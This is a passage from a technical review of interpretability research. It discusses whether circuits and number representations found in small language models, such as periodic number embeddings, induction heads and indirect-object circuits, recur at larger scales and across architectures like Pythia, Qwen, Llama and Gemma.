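where $\lfloor n/T \rfloor$ is $n$ divided by $T$, rounded down. Let $T=10$ and $A=1$. If $B=0.001$, the embedding of 23 is 3.002, and every number ending in 3 lies between 3.000 and 3.099. The ten groups are easy to separate. If $B=10$, each number's embedding is the number itself, so the last digits cycle from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line. A linear probe can cut a line into at most ten intervals, which limits its accuracy to

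$$\frac{1}{10}+\frac{9}{1000} = 10.9\%.$$

The power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because changing $B$ shifts all ten averages equally.

With $B=10$, that power would not stand out from the power at nearby periods, but a visible spike can also be misleading. Suppose each embedding is a wave with period 10 and height 0.3, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 numbers, the wave's power is about $1000\times0.3^2/4 \approx 22$ times the noise power at a nearby period. This would produce an obvious spike, even though the wave would be too faint to reveal the last digit of any one number.

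### What makes remainders readable

To find out which models achieve geometric convergence, Fu and colleagues trained several designs on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Most had about 300 million parameters. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

Scores are percentages on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. At period 10, the transformer scored 85, or about 87% accuracy. Gated DeltaNet, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size, scored 78. An LSTM, an older design that also reads one token at a time, scored at chance. Yet the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer. Its groups were so scattered that their separation, relative to their spread, was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's.

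The LSTM lacked the residual connections that give a transformer its residual stream. With them added, it scored 39 at period 10 and 85 at period 2. The number vectors separated better by remainder after this change, although residual connections have nothing to do with numbers.

Fu and colleagues then altered the transformer's training in various ways. All the versions in this table had similar spikes.

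| Training condition | Kappa at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72 |
| Text cut into pieces of 2 tokens | 41 |
| At most 8 numbers visible to each other | 77 |
| No numbers visible to each other | 45 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other documents | 29 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | Chance |

The model therefore learns remainders partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. Token frequencies alone produce the spike but not the readable structure.

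The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, had a smaller effect. Training with Muon instead of the more common AdamW raised the transformer's score from 72 to 85 but lowered the score of Mamba-2, another design, from 80 to 77.

Fu and colleagues also trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch on addition alone. The tokeniser splits long numbers into three-digit tokens. When the sums had up to nine digits, probes for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect with both optimisers. When every number fitted into one token, the probes stayed near chance and the spikes varied with the seed and optimiser.

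Their explanation connects these models to the toy networks. If a sum spans several tokens, each token of the answer is the sum of two three-digit blocks and any carry, modulo 1,000, so the model has to learn modular addition, and it develops periodic features. If the whole sum fits into one token, the model doesn't need modular addition and can use other solutions. The explanation also fits the GPT-2 XL trained from scratch, which used one token per number and had no periodic features.

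The number base determines which periods appear. Models trained on addition in base 15 developed readable remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15, while models trained in base 16 developed none. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because 10 and 15 can each be split into smaller factors that share no divisor greater than 1, and 16 can't.

### From 124 million to 671 billion parameters

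Fu and colleagues applied the same probes to eight published models. The table gives kappa for six of them.

| Model | Parameters | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99 | −4 | 99 | −9 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 100 | 34 | 100 | −7 | 100 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 100 | 99 | 100 | 6 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 100 | 74 | 100 | −10 | 100 |
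| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | −10 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100 | 99 | 100 | 84 | 100 |

The GPT-2 results alone would have supported the correct prediction that remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 are readable in DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 5,000 times larger. That is an unusually wide range of model sizes for interpretability research, though the finding concerns a feature of the embeddings and not a circuit. The GPT-2 results would also have suggested, wrongly, that DeepSeek-V3 has no readable remainders for 3 or 7.

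Factors other than size also matter, since Mamba-2.8B did better at period 3 than the slightly larger Llama, and GPT-2 did better at period 10 than the 300-million-parameter models from the controlled comparison. The Llama models are not fully independent cases, because Meta made the smallest partly by pruning a larger one.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, make the stronger claim that the periodic structure of number embeddings is almost perfectly universal. They found that eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families all had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. Given Fu and colleagues' results, shared frequencies are weak evidence for this claim, because models could learn them from the same writing habits in their training text.

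Another experiment by Štefánik and colleagues is more convincing. They trained probes to recover the exact value of numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. In six models, accuracy was above 90% at most layers, even for numbers the probes had not seen in training. However, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found little sign of waves in the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, although they were clear in most of the other models.

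A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Fu and colleagues looked for a link to performance by fine-tuning two of their models on long sums. The model trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on random numbers. But random numbers would also have disrupted much else the second model could learn about numbers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readable remainders. Removing waves, as Zhou and colleagues did, or replacing an activation with a fitted helix is a better test because it changes the feature and measures the effect on the answer.

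### Which parts of the toy circuit reappear

| Part of the toy clock | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|
| Numbers on circles | Present in most models tested, along with a line for size |
| Frequencies that vary with the seed | Absent after training on text, which consistently gives periods of 2, 5 and 10 |
| Multiplication that adds the angles | Possible in Llama-3.1-8B, but not isolated |
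| Waves that add up to favour one answer | Present in GPT-2 XL, with similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 |
| Circles that match the task's modulus | Absent in Llama-3.1-8B's calculations with months, weekdays and hours |

Llama can do this multiplication because each of its MLP neurons multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, Feucht and colleagues found that about 17 of the 28 addition neurons take one reading mainly from one number and the other reading mainly from the other number. They suspect that this helps the model combine the numbers. But in plain addition, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both readings.

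Months are the closest comparison to the toy task, because counting forward through the year is addition modulo 12. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, so we would expect it to answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway round that circle.

Feucht and colleagues found that it doesn't. The 28 neurons first calculate 6 + 8 = 14 in base 10, and later layers convert 14 to February. When they copied the relevant activations from questions about months into plain addition prompts, the model gave the ordinary sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. It never named a month. A circle for the answer became detectable only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two numbers in layer 18.

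This result comes from only one model, and Feucht and colleagues don't assume it applies to others. In that model, though, a researcher would have predicted the wrong algorithm from the months circle.

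## The same circuits at different sizes within one model family

GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B differ in data and design as well as size, so comparing how they do arithmetic can't show what size alone changes. Model families come closer to a controlled experiment. The research group EleutherAI, for example, trained every Pythia model on the same text. The larger Pythia models still have more layers, more heads and longer vectors, so a difference between two sizes could have several causes.

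### Induction heads from 13 million to 13 billion parameters

The earliest evidence concerns induction heads. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed the training of 34 transformers, including a series of six that ranged from a 4-layer model with 13 million parameters to a 40-layer model with 13 billion. Induction heads formed early in training in all six. To measure how much each model gained from earlier text, they compared its average loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. At every size, the difference was below 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) before the heads formed and about 0.4 nats afterwards.

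Olsson and colleagues argued that the mechanism was probably the same at every size, since none of their measurements showed a change. They rated this argument as only an analogy. Larger models have more heads, so other mechanisms could form at the same time and account for more of the gain. Olsson and colleagues could not rule this out, because they ablated heads only in the small models and had only about 15 checkpoints for each large one.

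*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes another type of head that recurs over a similar range of model sizes. Successor heads promote the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or 4 after 3. Gould and colleagues found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. Across sizes and designs, the heads relied on features that represent a number's remainder after division by 10, which fits the period-10 patterns in number embeddings.

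Both studies are good evidence that a component role recurs. Neither establishes that the role is equally important in a large model.

### Induction heads matter less for few-shot learning in larger models

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran ablations on larger models. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including seven sizes of Pythia and four of GPT-2. They tested few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt gave ten worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new case.

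Induction heads could help with this by copying patterns from the examples. Another candidate is the function vector head, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer revealed the task. They then replaced the output of head $h$ with $\bar h$, its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

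$$S(h) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ h \leftarrow \bar h) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

Heads with a high function vector score also tend to behave somewhat like induction heads, so ablating one group can remove part of the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top 2% of function vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads reduced it much more, and the gap widened with model size. In Pythia-70M, the two kinds of head were about equally important.

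The evidence is weakest for the smallest model, Pythia-70M. It has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, compared with about 20 in Pythia-6.9B. Pythia-70M's function vector scores were also low, perhaps because it is too small to form function vector heads properly.

Yin and Steinhardt measured something different from the earlier work, so their results don't refute it. Induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads for the difference in loss between early and late tokens in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap between the two kinds of head shrank as models grew. Someone extrapolating from a small model would have been right to expect induction heads in a large one, but could have been wrong about how the large model learns from examples.

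In Pythia's checkpoints, induction heads appeared after about 2 billion training tokens and function vector heads after about 34 billion. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism, which then replaces induction for few-shot learning.

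### Four tasks across the Pythia family

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks that other researchers had already studied:

| Task | Example | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |
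| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |

For each task, Tigges and colleagues used an automatic search to estimate how much each connection affected the score, and then to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance with no more than 5% of its connections. They repeated this at checkpoints throughout the 300 billion tokens of training. For the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, they measured performance but did not look for circuits.

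Components took on their roles on a similar schedule at every size. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and successor heads formed at around the same time. Name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned the indirect-object task. Trott found that previous-token heads in smaller Pythia models also formed on a similar schedule. Tigges and colleagues see the similar timing as support for the hypothesis that models learn the most frequently useful skills first, since all the models were trained on the same patterns equally often.

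The heads filling these roles changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, head 11.0 replaced head 5.9 as the main successor head. The model's performance stayed steady throughout. This is another reason not to look for a particular head's counterpart in a larger model.

### The indirect-object algorithm from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

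Tigges and colleagues worked out the indirect-object circuit in the final version of Pythia-160M and then checked three of its links in the larger models:

1. Name-mover and copy-suppression heads act directly on the output. A copy-suppression head lowers the logit of a word that has already appeared and that the model would otherwise be likely to repeat.
2. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name.
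3. Induction and duplicate-token heads tell the S-inhibition heads which name is repeated.

For each link, they calculated

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\text{effect of the heads with the expected role}}{\text{effect of all heads that feed the next step}}.$$

The shares were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the first link. They stayed fairly stable during training, even as heads changed roles. Pythia-70M never learned the task, so it had no circuit to compare. One clear difference between sizes was that the larger models used duplicate-token heads, while Pythia-160M relied on induction heads instead to detect the repeated name.

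This is good evidence that the algorithm and much of the wiring are the same in both models, even though one is about 18 times the size of the other. It also agrees with Sun and Toneva's comparison of activations in the same two models. The evidence for the third link is weaker, because Tigges and colleagues counted a head as an induction or duplicate-token head if its score was above average. A share of 50% also means that heads with unknown roles account for the other half of the effect.

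Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for indirect objects and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With at most six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the greater-than result is clear. Tigges and colleagues think more heads share each role in a larger model. A larger model's circuit can still be a smaller share of the model, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found for copying in Pythia.

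How circuits grow with model size may also depend on the type of attention. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that the attention mechanism predicts a circuit's shape more reliably than model size does. In models where groups of heads share keys and values, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads. In models with ordinary attention, such as Pythia, they spread over tens to hundreds of heads. Many recent model families use shared keys and values, so their circuits may not grow as Pythia's do.

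### Predicting errors in GPT-2 medium

A stricter test is whether researchers can use a small model's circuit to predict the effects of altering a larger model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tried this with GPT-2 medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. GPT-2 medium has about 345 million parameters, nearly three times as many as GPT-2 small.

Path patching in GPT-2 medium revealed all the component roles known from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, but the negative mover heads had the opposite effect on the answer. These heads lower the logit of whatever they attend to. In GPT-2 small, they attend to the correct name, which makes the model worse at the task. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 attends to the repeated name, which helps the model, and it had the largest direct effect of any head on the score. Someone extrapolating from GPT-2 small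 would have expected ablating this head to improve performance.

Merullo and colleagues then gave GPT-2 medium a different task. The prompt described three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one of them. The model always named one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The circuit for this task shared 25 of its 32 most important heads with the indirect-object circuit, including most of the heads that copy the answer.

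The S-inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike, and the negative mover was nearly inactive. Merullo and colleagues predicted from the indirect-object circuit that directing these heads to the wrong colours would make the mover heads attend less to those colours. They forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention between the two wrong colours.

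| Heads they redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| The negative mover | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new errors. As predicted, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, although the researchers hadn't altered those heads directly. This is strong evidence that the inhibition and mover heads are connected in GPT-2 medium as they are in GPT-2 small. The change isn't a practical way to repair a model, because the researchers had to know which answers were wrong.

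The prediction might be harder to repeat in larger versions of GPT-2. In a preliminary analysis, Merullo and colleagues listed the ten most important heads for each of the two tasks. The lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and none in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). Many of the important heads were still movers, so the roles seem to persist, but with different heads filling them for different tasks.

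### Tasks that small models can already do

Researchers can compare circuits across model sizes only on tasks that the smallest model can do, which limits their conclusions. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this limit and think it very possible that harder tasks, which more algorithms could solve, would show different trends.

That and the contravariance principle can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. A task that only large models can do is harder, which rules out some algorithms, but large models can also carry out algorithms that small ones can't. So we can't tell from the principle alone whether more or fewer algorithms are available to large models.

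The four tasks in the Pythia study also leave out cases where performance keeps improving with model size, which is where circuits are more likely to change. All the models except the smallest ended training at about the same level on each task, so a larger model had little to gain from a different method. Even on the indirect-object task, the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned more slowly than the mid-sized ones, and these are two of the models whose circuits Tigges and colleagues did not examine.

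The choice of test sentences also matters. The indirect-object circuit is usually described as removing the repeated name and outputting the other. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on sentences that repeat both names, for example by mentioning that Mary was happy before John gives someone the drink. An algorithm that removes the repeated name can't choose between them, but the model still preferred the indirect object ("Mary" in this example) in about 89% of cases.

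The circuit on its own did even better than the full model on the sentences with extra repeated names. Its score was 0.90 times the model's on the original sentences, 1.29 times when both names appeared twice, and 2.59 times when the right name appeared three times. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers isolate the circuit. Ablating the rest of the model removes the information that the right name is also repeated, so the circuit suppresses only the wrong name.

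Nainani and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small. When they searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original heads and some additional connections. The heads therefore generalised to these sentences better than the description of their function did. Two models could match on the standard sentences and still differ on the altered ones, so a comparison across sizes should include both kinds.

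### An ability that develops with size

To choose between "a" and "an", a model may need to represent a later word before it writes the article. Hanna and Ameisen studied this in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). One of their prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant".

The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a", the more common article. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were in between. On a similar task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so lack of knowledge doesn't explain all such failures.

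Hanna and Ameisen traced the mechanism with transcoders, which convert the output of each MLP into more readable features. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made the model worse at choosing "an". Multiplying their activity by five on failed examples made the models much better at choosing it, including the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. When these mid-sized models failed, far fewer of these features were active than when they succeeded. The smallest models seldom had any.

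Someone who studied only the 1.7-billion-parameter model would have found a preference for the common article and no sign of the mechanism that appears in larger models. The 4-billion-parameter model would have been a better guide because it already had an incomplete version of that mechanism, even though it often gave the wrong answer. Researchers who exclude every model that performs badly on a task could therefore miss the sizes at which a circuit begins to form.

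### Rhymes in models of up to 70 billion parameters

The mechanism in the previous example developed gradually, but *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports what looks like a sudden change in how one model family produces rhymes. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

Each model had to complete a rhyming couplet. If the first line ends in "fright", for example, the second might end in "night". Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position with those from the same line changed to end in "fear", then checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear" instead. They did this at the rhyme word and at the line break after it. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they replaced the activations in every layer.

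| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Most of these models attend back to the rhyme word when predicting the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit of this kind in the larger Qwen-3 models, which attend to the end of the first line as they approach the end of the second. Gemma-3-27B instead moves the rhyme information to the line break at around layer 30 of 62 and reads it from there. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Replacing the output of these heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole residual stream at the best single layer.

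The three smaller Gemma models gave the same result, and a researcher extrapolating from them would have made the wrong prediction about the fourth. Size alone doesn't explain the change, since Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are larger and still use the simpler method. Google trained the larger Gemma-3 models on more text than the smaller ones, and there is only one model of each size, so the cause could be training or chance. The patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts, though a separate intervention with many more prompts gave the same overall result.

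In all three families, the rhyme became easier to read from the line break as models grew. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, a probe at the line break was 11 percentage points more accurate than one at the next word. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it was 38 points more accurate. But replacing this information in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models had almost no effect on their rhymes, although the probe results alone would have suggested that these models used it too.

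### Partial explanations of very large models

Detailed circuit studies of very large models are rare. In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. They found that activation patching and other existing methods still worked at that size, and they identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that promoted the letter of the right answer.

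On ordinary questions, some of these heads seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as second or third, but this explained only part of what the heads did when the researchers replaced the usual labels A to D with random letters. One of the roles they described also seems to exist in a much smaller model, GPT-2 medium, where some heads collect information about which object a question concerns. Merullo and colleagues called these "content gatherer" heads because they resembled heads of that name in Chinchilla. This resemblance is qualitative and between models from different developers, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison within a family.

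Larger models may also share more of their features between languages. Lindsey and colleagues found that the proportion of shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was more than twice that in a smaller model. A small model might therefore have separate English and French features for a concept that a larger model represents once. Haiku's size is unknown, so it is hard to say how much larger a model has to be before such features merge.

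## The same tasks across architectures and training recipes

Most small research models also differ from deployed ones in training data, tokeniser and attention mechanism. If a circuit depends on any of these, finding it at every size of Pythia is weak evidence that a deployed model has it. Researchers have begun to compare circuits across model families and architectures, mostly in models with 130 million to 9 billion parameters.

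### Comparing two numbers

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" All six answered at least 98% correctly. Swapping the two numbers reverses the answer, so the researchers patched activations from a "Yes" question into the matching "No" question and measured how much of the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits each head restored.

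| Model | Strongest head | Next strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8% | 7% |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the two strongest heads are both in layer 24. The residual stream's two main directions of variation separated "Yes" questions from "No" questions at that layer's output, but not at its input. Pushing either head's output along its own main direction often flipped the answer. Path patching showed that head 20.12 feeds both heads, and that one of them drives a neuron that promotes "Yes" and the other a neuron that promotes "No".

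The other Qwen models also had one or two heads that seemed to create the signal, in layer 17, 18 or 22. These models span two generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, so the pattern held across at least some changes in training recipe. In Llama and Gemma, the answer was already visible before the layer with the strongest head, so that head seemed to pass on a signal from elsewhere. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these two models spread the computation over many heads.

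Their measurements support this conclusion for Gemma but not for Llama, whose strongest head stands out more than Qwen2.5-7B's. They also used path patching only in the Qwen models, so they did not compare wiring across families. A signal can exist in a model without affecting its two main directions of variation, so the Qwen heads may be amplifying one too. The best-supported difference is when the answer becomes easy to see. All six models were sensitive to the first digit of each number.

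### Three models of about the same size

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, held size roughly constant. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE is a mixture of experts that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, and its training data are similar to OLMo's. Xu selected heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from doing the same to random heads in the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy on the indirect-object task, in percentage points.

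| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |

*CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding circuits, describes the indirect-object circuit as independent of architecture in principle. Xu's results, however, suggest that the importance of the circuit's parts depends on architecture. In Pythia 1B, the previous-token heads were essential to the indirect-object task. Ablating them left accuracy on the greater-than task unchanged, so the ablation did not damage the model in general.

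However, the table exaggerates the differences. Ablating Pythia's name movers alone slightly improved accuracy, but ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name. Each group apparently compensates when only the other is ablated. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition heads barely affected accuracy but cut the average logit difference between the names from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore matter in all three models, although accuracy alone would not have revealed this in OLMoE.

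Xu ran the same kind of test on three more tasks. On the greater-than task, all three models were 99.6% accurate. Ablating the five heads that attended most to the starting year lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo. Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model shared both the same most important type of head and a similar effect size. That depends on what counts as similar, because when the models had to recall which city a person lived in, previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 32 and 38 points.

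There is also reason for caution about Xu's set-up, in which GPT-2 small preferred the right name in only 57% of indirect-object sentences, compared with 99.3% in the original study of that circuit.

Other comparisons across families have found more agreement. Yin and Steinhardt found that in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2, few-shot learning depends more on function vector heads than on induction heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B both have two kinds of induction head, one that copies tokens and one that copies concepts.

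*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) compared MLP neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and patched in their activations from a question that asks only for the country. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("France" in this example) to the final one ("Paris"). Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

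The intervention worked in all three families, but the number of neurons needed varied. Yavuz tested every subset of each group. For a question about *The Lion King*, four neurons were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In Gemma, seven of the eight groups that changed the answer contained two separate subsets that could each change it alone, compared with three of ten in Qwen. Part of the effect was general disruption, since activations from an unrelated question also greatly weakened the preference for the right answer.

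### Grouped-query attention

One design difference could explain why some families have more concentrated circuits. In ordinary attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values (the information it copies). In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n$ key-value heads, each key-value head serves

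$$r = \frac{h}{n}$$

query heads. Developers use this design because a model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory while it writes, and sharing them cuts that memory by a factor of $r$. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads in each layer, so $r$ is 6. The six query heads in a group can attend to different positions, but at any one position they all have the same information to copy.

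In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table gives the number of heads Venkatesh had to ablate, starting with the most important, before performance fell by 80%. The factual recall task was to complete sentences such as "The capital of France is", and it included only facts that every model in the family could recall.

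| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

If the type of attention matters more than size, as Venkatesh concludes, large deployed models could be easier to analyse than researchers expect.

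The counts are not directly comparable, because ablating a key-value head in Qwen2.5-1.5B disables all six query heads that share it. Six ablations could disable up to 36 of the model's 336 query heads, compared with 22 of 384 in Pythia-1.4B. Measured in query heads, Qwen's induction circuit may be no smaller than Pythia's. The experiment does show that a model with shared keys and values has fewer, larger points of failure.

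Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokeniser and recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B also use grouped-query attention, so they offer an informal check. In Gemma, the number-comparison signal was spread over many heads, so sharing keys and values does not guarantee a concentrated circuit.

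### Factual recall and layer 0

The most important head for factual recall was in layer 4 of Qwen2.5-0.5B but in layer 0, the first layer, of the 1.5B and 7B models. Ablating every head in layer 0 lowered accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, meaning that the circuit reorganises abruptly between two sizes.

The paper is inconsistent about how many ablations are enough to cause 80% damage in the smallest model. Its table lists one, but its text also gives eight. If the correct number is one, the circuit moved to another layer without becoming more concentrated.

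A more serious problem is that ablating heads in layer 0 may damage the whole model, because every later layer depends on what these heads do to the raw tokens. In both larger models, the same key-value head in layer 0 was the most important for factual recall and for the indirect-object task, which have little in common. Venkatesh's control ablations were in other layers, so they can't rule out general damage from layer 0. In OLMo 1B, Xu found that ablating five random heads in layer 0 lowered accuracy at continuing ordered series by an average of 57.5 points. A large fall in performance after an ablation in layer 0 is therefore weak evidence of a circuit for a particular task.

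The type of ablation may make this worse, because Venkatesh set the heads' values to zero. When Yavuz zeroed 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, the model's preference for the right answer on multiple-choice questions about capital cities fell by 27%. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, not information about a particular city. The layer-0 heads in Qwen2.5 could be doing the same. Researchers could test this by replacing each head's output with its output on other facts and by checking how the ablation affects predictions on ordinary text.

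This objection doesn't apply to the induction results in the same way, because Qwen2.5's strongest induction heads are mostly in the middle layers.

### Does Pythia-160M have an induction circuit?

Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, which would make it an exception among models of its size. But Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in the model's indirect-object circuit, and Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, observed induction heads forming in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters.

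Even Venkatesh's own measurements include a head in Pythia-160M that puts 67% of its attention on the position an induction head should attend to. The negative result comes from a test of how much better than chance the model predicts the next token in a repeated random sequence. Assigning every token the same probability would score 0, but Pythia-160M scored −7.7 nats, so it must have been confidently predicting wrong tokens. This suggests a problem with the test or an odd response to random text rather than a missing circuit.

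Chen and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on the effect of changing only the training data. They estimated how much each training sample contributed to the induction heads, then retrained the models with up to 10% of the samples removed or duplicated. Removing the most influential samples delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating them sped it up. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect. The influential samples were often repetitive text, such as LaTeX and XML code.

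The heads still reached similar scores in both sets of models by the end of training. Within the range Chen and colleagues tested, the data affected when induction heads formed but not whether they formed. Another developer's corpus could differ in far more than 10% of its text, and Chen and colleagues did not retrain any model above 160 million parameters.

### Code concepts in Qwen and DeepSeek

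Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two models for writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Programming languages suit this kind of comparison because their grammar supplies a fixed list of concepts. Wilam tested 58 from Python and 57 from Rust. For the Python `for` loop, the method works as follows:

1. Give the model many prompts that contain a `for` loop and differ in everything else. Let $A$ be the set of neurons that are active on all of them.
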